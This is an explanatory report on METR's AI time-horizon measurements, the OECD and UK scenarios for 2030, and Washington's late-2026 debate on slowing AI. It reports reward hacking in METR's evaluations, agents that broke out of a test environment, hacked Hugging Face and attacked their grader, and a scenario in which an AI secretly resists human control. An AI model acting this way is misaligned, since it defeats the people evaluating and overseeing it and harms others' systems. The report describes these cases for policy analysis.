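METR ran short of hard tasks while the trend was still continuing. Its January 2026 revision had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of the upper limit of its ability, so the confidence interval for its time horizon extends much further above the estimate than below it. Lee reported that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

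The longer tasks METR added in November should help, but they bring a new problem. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the earlier tasks was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are, on average, about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

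There may be similar stretches among tasks that take weeks. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, the horizon could jump without much improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the curve could flatten while the models improve at their usual pace. If METR's chart plateaus in future, people will need to check the difficulty of the tasks before concluding that AI capability has plateaued. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend up to now.

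The estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the chart without treating each task's length as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its longest tasks to its best programmers, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. METR hasn't published the data to check this.

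On 3 March 2026, eleven days after publishing its first figure for Opus 4.6, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Lee's figure of 12 hours came after the correction. METR also warns that its tracker is not a complete record of the most capable models. For instance, it lacked horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and a gap like that can easily look like a pause in progress.

Cheating is becoming a larger source of uncertainty in METR's estimates. Models sometimes get a passing mark without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs, which several people review before it settles the score. These decisions can change the result a lot. If a model passes half of its 10-hour tasks and reviewers reject a fifth of those passes, its success rate at that length falls to 40%, and on the curve described earlier its horizon drops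 from 10 hours to about 6.

Even a perfectly measured 50% horizon would be a poor guide to reliability. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a very low bar for anyone who wants to depend on the work. If the curve relating success rate to task length kept its shape at higher success rates, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR can't test this, because it would need many more very short tasks. The 50% figure is also an average across tasks. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a company that knew which tasks were which could rely on it for some of them.

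The hardest limit to overcome is that most work isn't software. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace office workers, because the tasks are contrived and the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. This goes too far, because METR found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. METR also found exponential trends in several other fields, though with very different horizons.

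In some fields, however, the method fails. When METR tried it on questions about videos, the time a person needed hardly predicted whether a model would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study that found a similarly weak link across a broad range of economically important tasks. Where the time a task takes a person doesn't predict how hard it is for a model, saying that a model can handle "two-hour tasks" means little, and a ministry interested in legal or medical work would need another way to measure progress there.

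## Government scenarios for 2030

A finance ministry has to write next year's budget whatever METR's chart shows, and by 2026 its advisers could not agree on how AI would develop. Officials in Paris and London responded by writing scenarios instead of a single forecast. Departments can use these to find out where their plans would fail.

Bengio and colleagues are just as undecided about 2030 in the International AI Safety Report, and they call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose useless or harmful rules because it knows too little, but if it waits for firm evidence, it may be unprepared when the harm occurs. Scenarios are meant to help governments identify measures worth taking before they have that evidence.

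### Four futures from the OECD

The OECD, which advises its mostly rich member countries on economic policy, published scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues in February 2026. The team reviewed evidence up to October 2025 and interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics. They could not rule out any of four outcomes and declined to give probabilities. To illustrate the outcomes, they extended METR's time horizon to mid-2030 under four assumptions, starting from the original estimate of 137 minutes for GPT-5.

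| Scenario | Assumption | Software tasks in mid-2030 | The same in eight-hour days | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then nothing | 4 hours | About half a day | Speed of passenger aircraft since 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 6 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | One doubling every 7 months | 24 days | 72 days | Moore's law |
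| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Over 90 days | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

The fourth column is included because the third is easy to misread. Eight doublings at seven months each take 56 months, roughly the time from late 2025 to mid-2030. Doubling 137 minutes eight times gives about 35,000 minutes, which is 24 days of round-the-clock work, or more than three months of work for an employee. However, the written description of the same scenario refers to tasks that take a person roughly a month.

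Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the 10% in the last scenario is "relatively arbitrary", and the projected date depends heavily on it. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, they would expect the same level of AI in 2027. With 3% they would expect it in 2034, and with no speed-up in 2037. The assumption also can't hold for long. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 7 / 0.1 = 70 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite in 2031. The OECD avoids this by not projecting time horizons beyond one month, where it thinks task length stops being a useful measure.

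Software is only one of seven kinds of task in the projections. The time that a car can drive itself without human help was doubling only every 20 months, so it reaches just one day by 2030 even in the accelerating scenario. Hobbs and colleagues also describe variants in which progress is uneven in ways that past trends don't suggest. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems reason well but can't retain what they learn on the job. Such systems would be poor replacements for a ministry's caseworkers, even if they programmed well.

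Most of the experts expected an outcome within the two middle scenarios, but with low confidence. Some thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, while others doubted that AI would match human abilities even over several decades.

### The "stalls" scenario after one year

The OECD's "stalls" figure for 2030 is a time horizon of 4 hours 34 minutes, twice GPT-5's 137 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that on the same set of tasks in December 2025, two months before the OECD published the figure. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours. METR's newer tasks raise the "stalls" figure to about 6 hours, so Opus 4.6's estimate is one doubling beyond the supposed plateau, though the lower end of its confidence interval, 5 hours, falls below it.

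The other projections were too low as well. If the horizon was 3 hours when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, then under the OECD's assumptions it would have reached 6 hours by November 2026 if progress stalled, 11 if it slowed, 13 if it continued and 15 if it accelerated. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, so even the fastest scenario was too low unless that figure is overstated by a factor of more than two and a half.

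The main mistake was the starting rate. All the scenarios with growth begin with a doubling time of seven months, the average since 2019, although METR had already found a doubling time of under five months for models released since 2024. As a result, all four scenarios, which were meant to cover the plausible range, proved too low within 15 months, at least for software.

The growth scenarios are still close together at that point. METR's measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 11 hours from 15, but by mid-2030 "slows" and "continues" differ by a factor of 12. An official would need several years of data to tell which scenario is coming true, unless the trend moves outside the whole range, as it seems to have done.

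None of this rules out a later stall. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, and nothing measured in 2026 contradicts that. The scenario's description of systems that struggle with novel problems also holds up better than its number, since it fits how badly models did when METR asked them to design evaluations. But anyone who still uses the February text as the cautious case should at least raise its plateau to the current level.

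### The British scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which supports the UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. It worked on the report with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The office wants every department to use the scenarios as a shared baseline so that the Treasury and the Home Office, for instance, don't unknowingly plan for different futures.

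The method dates from 2023, when the team picked five factors that were both important and very uncertain and gave each two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations. It removed the ones that made no sense, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the most likely. For the new edition, the Government Office for Science separated labour displacement from adoption and rewrote the five scenarios. The six factors are now capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation, each scored from 1 to 5.

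| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement | The UK in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | AI adds little to growth, and a market correction in 2028 hurts investment |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | Freely downloadable models nearly match the best, and attackers use them too |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | The economy booms while people still supervise most tasks |
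| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Unemployment reaches recession levels and profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | AI improves itself, and the leading system secretly resists human control |

The capability scores correspond to three trajectories. In the slowest, AI completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. In the middle one, it matches an average person at most mental work and, in its best subjects, completes tasks that would take a person a month or longer. In the fastest, it outperforms experts at almost everything and can pursue goals over any length of time.

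Even a capability score of 1 means AI that is substantially better than in mid-2026, so the British set has no equivalent of the OECD scenario in which progress stalls. Raising the lower end of the range was reasonable after the results of early 2026. But both slow scenarios have the slowdown starting only after 2028, which seems too narrow. Investors could lose patience in 2027, and a department that tested its plans against all five scenarios would not have considered that possibility.

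The middle trajectory also assumes slower progress than the word "continued" suggests. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that AI's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching a month of work (167 hours) by mid-2030, 52 months later, would take 3.8 doublings of almost 14 months each. If AI had to complete a month of work correctly 80% of the time, its 50% horizon would need to be about five times as long, which still allows 8.5 months per doubling. Both rates are slower than METR's original trend.

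This is defensible, because the middle trajectory covers most work that people can do remotely, and AI is much weaker at a lot of that work than at software. The Government Office for Science also warns that its scenarios draw on several kinds of evidence and expert judgement and don't simply extend one benchmark. But "a month or longer" covers a wide range. At one doubling every seven months, METR's trend line would reach about 2,000 hours, or a year of work, by mid-2030.

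The document could confuse readers trying to work out the current pace. In its introduction, the time horizon rises from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling about every three months. But GPT-4 had already reached 4 minutes in March 2023, and measuring from that date gives a doubling time of almost five months. An annex gives seven months. Since all departments are supposed to share this baseline, it would have been better to choose one rate and explain it.

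### What happened to the 2023 set

The UK government published the earlier scenarios in April 2025, long after experts had helped to write them. Between the experts' work and publication, the AI time horizon that METR measures grew more than 20-fold, and it grew several-fold again before the government replaced the scenarios.

The slowest scenario in the 2023 set, "AI Disappoints", became the most outdated. The Government Office for Science replaced it with "Slow Burn" because it now considers AI unlikely to "conclusively disappoint". The team also reviewed the five factors, found that they still covered the main uncertainties, and made only small changes to them.

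The accuracy of the earlier capability assumptions is hard to judge further because the scores are relative to the AI that existed when the team wrote the scenarios and to the years remaining until 2030. The scenario "AI Wild West" had a capability score of 3 in the old set, while its successor, Open Frontier, has a 1. The team may have become more pessimistic about this scenario, or a 1 in 2026 may describe roughly what a 3 described in 2023. If each scenario had included a few measurable predictions, such as the length of the software tasks AI could complete, people could have checked the old set quickly.

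Some of the other revisions had nothing to do with new AI systems. The old scenario in which AI disrupted the workforce had an adoption score of only 3. The Government Office for Science raised it to 5 because AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it. That was also true in 2023, so the original combination was incoherent, even though the method was designed to remove such combinations.

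### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Neither the OECD nor the British team estimated how likely its scenarios were. The objection to omitting probabilities is that people will make poor estimates of their own anyway.

One way to get probabilities from the scenarios is to treat them all as equally likely. With the OECD's four, this gives a 50% chance that progress at least continues at its recent pace and a 25% chance that it accelerates. With the five British scenarios, the same chances are 60% and 20%. These numbers depend only on how many scenarios each set includes for each trajectory. If the British set had included a second version of Take-Off, the implied chance of acceleration would have risen from 20% to 33% without any new evidence about AI.

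A minister can also misuse the scenarios by planning only for the middle ones. The minister is then relying on a single forecast again, without the protection that the scenarios were meant to provide. This is tempting because the expectations of the OECD's experts matched the two middle scenarios.

The UK's Department of Health and Social Care took a third approach. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and tested its policies against only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. It argued that the question for the health service is how to deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether it will exist. This makes sense for an exercise about extreme pressures, but it leaves out Slow Burn, the scenario in which a plan to rely on AI would most obviously fail. In Slow Burn, public opposition and worries about reliability keep AI out of many uses in healthcare.

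The reply to the objection comes from planning under deep uncertainty, where people don't know the full range of possible outcomes, let alone the odds. The Government Office for Science argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. An invented probability, such as 30%, would only give the appearance of knowledge. Officials should instead look for plans that work tolerably well in every scenario, because those plans don't depend on the odds.

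The case against assigning probabilities is right about false precision but overstates the lack of data. One year of measurements was enough to rule out the OECD's scenario of a plateau at the 2025 level. Preparing for Take-Off also uses money that could go to hospitals, so policymakers have to judge whether that scenario is likely enough to justify the expense, even if they refuse to write down a probability.

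It is more useful for officials to ask how likely a slowdown would have to be to change their minds than to ask how likely one is. They can often answer the first question even when their advisers disagree.

The three official documents agree that the range is this wide, but they draw on some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of three separate investigations would be. These are sensible people to ask, but their roles overlap. Bengio was one of the nine experts the OECD interviewed, and members of his report's writing team contributed to the OECD paper. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted that paper, also advised on or reviewed the British scenarios as an outside expert.

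### A grid connection under three trajectories

Suppose the British government has to decide in 2026 whether to pay for a grid connection for new AI data centres. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The connection costs £1 billion, and there are three options:

- **Build now**, so that the connection is ready in 2030.
- **Wait** until 2028 for better evidence and then start from nothing, which makes it two years late.
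- **Prepare**, by spending £100 million of the total now on land, permits and design and deciding in 2028 whether to build, which makes it six months late.

If AI progress slows, nobody needs the connection. If progress continues, each year of delay costs the economy £400 million, and if it accelerates sharply, £800 million. The table shows each option's regret, which is how much worse it is than the best option for a given trajectory.

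| Option | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | £1,000 million | £0 | £0 |
| Wait | £0 | £800 million | £1,600 million |
| Prepare | £100 million | £200 million | £400 million |

Preparing is never the best choice in hindsight, but a government that only wanted to limit its worst mistake would prepare, because the largest regret from preparing is £400 million, compared with £1 billion from building and £1.6 billion from waiting.

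It can also work out how much the probabilities matter. With take-off left out, progress either slows, with probability *p*, or continues. Compared with building now, preparing saves £900 million if progress slows and costs £200 million more if it continues, so preparing is better when 900*p* > 200(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 18%. Compared with waiting, preparing costs £100 million more if progress slows and saves £600 million if it continues, so it is better when *p* is below 86%. If the alternative to a slowdown is a take-off, the limits become 31% and 92%.

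An adviser who thinks a slowdown has a 35% chance and one who thinks it has an 80% chance can therefore recommend the same thing without first settling their argument about AI. This is the strongest argument for scenarios without probabilities, but such scenarios aren't always enough. If preparing cost £400 million instead of £100 million, it would be better than both alternatives only when *p* was between 25% and 60%, again leaving out the take-off. The two advisers would then disagree about what to do, and the minister would have to decide which of them to believe.

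The scenarios also include factors that the simple table leaves out. In Open Frontier, progress slows but firms still adopt AI fairly widely, so the connection might be partly used. In Transformation Economy, high energy prices and planning rules hold back British data centres. Firms rent computing from the rest of Europe and the profits leave the country, which is a reason to build in Britain. In Take-Off, a partnership between the US government and American companies controls the best systems, and Britain gets limited access months later. A British data centre might then have less to run than was assumed in the figure of £800 million a year.

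A retraining budget is harder to set from AI capability alone. The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same capability score, but unemployment is stable in one, while only half of displaced workers find new jobs in the other. The difference is whether firms use AI to help their staff or to replace them. This supports the argument by Sarma and colleagues at RAND that workforce policy can respond to job losses as they appear. Governments can also adjust the number of training places each year more easily than they can build part of a grid connection.

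### Signposts and triggers

The option to prepare works only if someone makes a decision in 2028. Otherwise the government will have bought land and permits without deciding what to do with them. A signpost is an observation that shows which future is becoming more likely, and a trigger is a level of that observation at which the government has agreed in advance to take a specific action.

The Government Office for Science tells departments to ask how they would know which scenario they were moving towards and what they would have to measure. It proposes no triggers of its own, which is a large gap in a document meant to give everyone the same baseline. Sarma and colleagues, for example, suggest rethinking plans if AI can complete software projects that take several weeks. European and American laws use compute thresholds as triggers.

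A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose a security agency needs 18 months to prepare for AI that can complete month-long software tasks half the time. If the length of tasks AI can complete this reliably doubles every seven months, it will double 2.6 times in 18 months, so the trigger should be at 28 hours. If it doubles every four months, it will double 4.5 times, and the trigger should be at about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the 7-hour level in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has passed both levels if the reports are right.

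By the same arithmetic, a trigger set at several-week projects would come late for some purposes. If "several" means three, the horizon would be 120 hours when the trigger is met, and AI would reach month-long projects two to three months later. That leaves time for an emergency meeting but not for a new law. The trigger may still work well for reconsidering a long-term strategy, which is closer to what Sarma and colleagues had in mind.

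Measurement errors make it hard to choose the exact rule. With the trigger at 7 hours, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 would have set it off, but a cautious official using the lower end of the interval, 5 hours, would not have acted. Waiting for a second model to confirm the result prevents some false alarms, but if that takes six months, the horizon may have nearly tripled. Cheap, reversible actions should therefore require less evidence than closing a programme or passing an emergency law.

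Governments also need triggers for scaling back their plans if AI progress slows, or the plans can only become more ambitious. Hobbs and colleagues give reasons why progress might stall, and some of these could serve as triggers, such as a sharp fall in AI investment or larger models that bring hardly any improvement. They also expected the growth of reasoning training to slow, which would be another good indicator if companies published how much compute they use for it. Investment is easier to track because listed companies have to report their capital spending every quarter.

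The grid connection is worth building if data centres will use the electricity, so operators' commitments are a better guide than AI capability. The decision in 2028 could depend on whether operators have signed contracts for, say, half of the electricity and paid a deposit. Models might improve enormously while companies build their data centres in Norway, and measuring the models' time horizons would not reveal that.

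## Washington and the calls to slow AI development, September to December 2026

In the fastest of the British government's scenarios for 2030, AI improves itself. Three months after the scenario was published, the head of a leading AI company said that AI was starting to do this. In August 2025, two White House advisers had said that events had disproved predictions of a rapid take-off. Officials in Washington now had to judge whether AI capability was growing faster than the earlier trend.

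### What insiders and scientists told Washington

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was an attack in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, hacked the code-sharing site Hugging Face, and tried to hack the software that was grading them.

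The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast combines this incident with the trend in AI capability. Over 6 to 12 months, a time horizon that doubles every four months grows 3- to 8-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows 2- to 3-fold. Nobody can tell how much the time horizon would have to grow before a swarm could take over the internet, so the date is Amodei's own judgement.

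He did not ask for a halt. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company with the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement that would include China. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said they agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

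Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) had already covered the claim about self-improvement in June. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then used chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 had agents that could write entire files. By September, employees were speaking out as well. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit on 8 September. Extrapolating AI's capabilities into the future, he argued that AI with the same independence could cause "extreme havoc" (WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026)).

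On 16 September Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing for members of Congress. The speakers he had announced were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped pioneer the methods behind current AI; the physicist Max Tegmark; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). When someone asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reported that he said researchers used to expect superintelligence in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and that many now expected it in a few.

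Some of that fall is due to the passing of time, since a 30-year forecast made ten years ago has 20 years left, and the rest is due to forecasters changing their minds. Forecasts that keep moving in one direction suggest that forecasters have been adjusting too slowly, which is a reason to plan for an earlier date than the official one. But the pattern can't show that the newest forecast is right, and it doesn't particularly support a one-year deadline.

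If Hinton was right about the deadline, Congress had already missed it, because a law first drafted in September 2026 that took 24 months to enter into force would arrive in September 2028, a year too late. Amodei had made a similar complaint about slow institutions in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

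### How the trend could break upward

Better AI speeds up AI research, but researchers also use up the easy improvements, so each doubling of capability takes more research than the last. If each doubling makes research *f* times as fast and the next one needs *g* times as much research, the next doubling takes *g*/*f* times as long as the one before.

If *f* is 1.2 and *g* is 1.3, each doubling takes about 8% longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI is doing more of the research. If *f* is 1.3 and *g* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 8% less time. The feedback loop sustains itself only in this case, and the line on a logarithmic chart bends upward. If *f* and *g* are equal, growth is exponential and the line stays straight. So AI speeding up research does not prove that the trend is about to accelerate. The speedup may be part of what has kept the line straight while progress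 became harder.

The table shows how much capability would grow in each case, if the first doubling took four months.

| Each doubling takes | Growth after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 2.8-fold | 7-fold | 31-fold |
| The same time | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 10% less time than the last | 2.9-fold | 10-fold | 415-fold |

Existing measurements could not distinguish these cases after six months, and could do so only with difficulty after a year. After two years, the cases differ by a factor of 13. An official who wants to know sooner which one is happening needs evidence about how research works inside the companies.

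The best outside evidence for Amodei's general claim is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic sped up in October 2025, mostly because of AI-assisted research. Amodei, however, wrote that the acceleration began around the summer of 2026. METR didn't finish its work until October 2026, so when officials responded to his essay in September, they had little evidence beyond the companies' own statements.

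The loop sustains itself only if research keeps getting faster, so a single increase in speed doesn't show that it does. If coding agents roughly halve the time research takes and nothing else changes, the trend line becomes steeper once and then stays straight.

Whether it does depends on the parts of research that AI can't yet do. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

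1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

When AI does half of the work 10 times as fast, research becomes 1.8 times as fast. Doing the same half 100 times as fast raises this only to 1.98, because the other half still takes people as long as before. If AI could do 90% of the work 10 times as fast, research would become 5.3 times as fast. Further acceleration therefore depends mainly on AI taking over new kinds of research work.

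The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's agents complete more research tasks without help than they did in March, which suggests the share is growing. But Naam's low estimate of their reliability suggests people still have to check most of the work, and models did badly when METR asked them to design new evaluations. AI clearly contributes to its own progress, but nobody has shown publicly that each doubling now makes the next one faster.

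### The reasons officials gave

Few officials disputed that AI was improving quickly. They disagreed about how dangerous it was, what regulation would cost and whether the people warning about it were credible.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, made the clearest claim about the trend itself. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that the technology was advancing "far more rapidly than we originally assumed". Reported progress overtook all four of the OECD's scenarios within 15 months, which supports his claim, at least for software. He also wrote that change was coming faster than even the AI labs had thought possible, but this claim is weaker because Amodei's 2025 forecast for AI-written code had proved too fast.

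President Trump's reasons concerned the danger of AI and the people calling for regulation. In a post on 14 September, which Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, links to, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that might drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Neither argument implies that progress is slowing. In the same post he predicted that AI and data centres would do more for the economy than oil or the internet, which suggests he did not think the technology was near its limit.

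His question about motives is a good one, but it can support the opposite conclusion. People usually give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, and an executive who asks for rules that would bankrupt his company probably means what he says. But the companies' interests were mixed. Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a stock market listing, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Investors may like to hear that its product is almost too powerful to control, and limits on the pace of progress could make it harder for rivals to catch up. The value of the warning therefore depends on how much the companies are willing to give up.

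House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Trump made the same argument, which depends on AI continuing to improve, because falling behind would matter much less if the technology were about to level off.

How much a slowdown would hurt the United States depends on its length and on the size of the American lead. If American companies were 12 months ahead and worked at half speed while Chinese companies continued as before, the lead would shrink by six months each year and last two years. A six-month lead would last one year. Johnson's argument is therefore strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but much weaker against a law that requires audits or incident reports, which might hardly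 slow development.

China gave little sign that it would slow down too. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer relied mostly on the people giving the warnings. He said "Warning bells are ringing louder than they ever have" and demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of advanced models, Chinese access to chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. The loudness of a warning is poor evidence, but asking for a briefing was a sensible response to claims that only the companies could check.

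Sanders also relied on experts, though his main argument was about the danger of continuing. He took the fast pace of AI development as given, and in December he told the Senate that it was "insane" to keep building a rapidly expanding technology that many of the most knowledgeable people say nobody can control.

Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that attacks by swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the havoc these systems could cause. This claim is about what AI can already do, so it would justify some precautions even if models never improved again. They added that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

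John Kennedy of Louisiana, the only Republican at Hinton's briefing, said Congress had to take seriously even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species (SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026)). This argument does not depend on whether the trend continues, but it gives no basis for choosing between an audit and a ban. Kennedy later asked the Senate to pass by unanimous consent a bill on shutting down runaway agents, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it.

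### The accord, the bills and the election

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an accord on superintelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits (Associated Press, via WPXI). Trump called it "morally binding". Schiff replied in October that the profit motive was too strong for self-policing to work, and that a company that put safety first risked falling behind (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

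Amodei also thought voluntary cooperation wasn't enough by itself. He wanted companies to start with it because passing laws takes time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In Congress there was no shortage of bills. The main ones differ in what they assume about the pace of progress.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | What it assumes |
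|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Make developers keep the ability to shut their systems down | Very little, since a shutdown might be necessary at any pace |
| Frontier Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits and incident reports, and let the government suspend development in an emergency | Officials will notice a serious danger in time |
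| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists | Superintelligence could arrive before safeguards do |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Khanna (Democrat) | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | The feedback loop could run out of control |

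Definitions could cause trouble for the last two. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists the ability to accelerate AI research among the Sanders bill's criteria for superintelligence. If METR is right about Anthropic, existing models already meet this criterion. A law that applied to any model that meets it would ban products that companies already use, and one that required a model to meet every criterion might not apply until it was too late.

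Senators from both parties were also revising a 2023 bill to address catastrophic risk. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks. But the House recessed for six weeks, until after the election, and none of the bills in the table had become law by early December.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported that they were preparing legislation on AI systems and data centres for January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of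 both chambers, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

Some Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats on catastrophic risk from AI. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said he hoped the parties would find common ground on it, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But he opposed a Democratic proposal for a special committee on AI. Some incoming Democratic committee heads were also lobbying against it because they wanted to keep their authority over AI. Schumer, whom his party re-elected as leader on 1 December, had not taken a side.

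Congress moved faster on issues that did not require a judgment about future AI capability. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the energy costs of data centres. House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill after a scandal over Chinese access to Nvidia's chips.

Lori Trahan's revision of the Frontier Act would do the most to settle the argument about the trend. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement and override only less strict state laws. Regulators could then check every few months whether AI was taking over more kinds of research work and whether research was still speeding up, instead of relying on one outside investigation with redacted evidence. Jay Obernolte, her Republican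 co-author, had not agreed to the changes.

Schiff was also preparing for the opposite outcome. In late November he planned a resolution against bailing out investors "should the AI industry falter", according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). A week later, in *AI Isn't Too Big to Fail*, Schiff (2026) warned of a financial crisis if companies couldn't repay the $1 trillion that he said investors had put into AI over the past year. This warning is compatible with his September one, because capability can rise quickly while revenue falls short of what the data centres cost. Taking both possibilities seriously is roughly what departments are meant to do with the British scenarios.

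### What a 14-day speed limit would change

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles. Risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators were familiar ideas, but Amodei also wanted speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

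This is a small concession. Suppose a new model arrives every three months and makes research 20% faster than its predecessor did. With the waiting period, Anthropic's researchers would use the older model for 14 of every 91 days, and research would be about 2.6% slower on average. A doubling that would have taken four months would take about three days longer.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate. He supposed that models would reach a dangerous level of capability six generations after runaway self-improvement began. Six waiting periods would delay that by 84 days in total.

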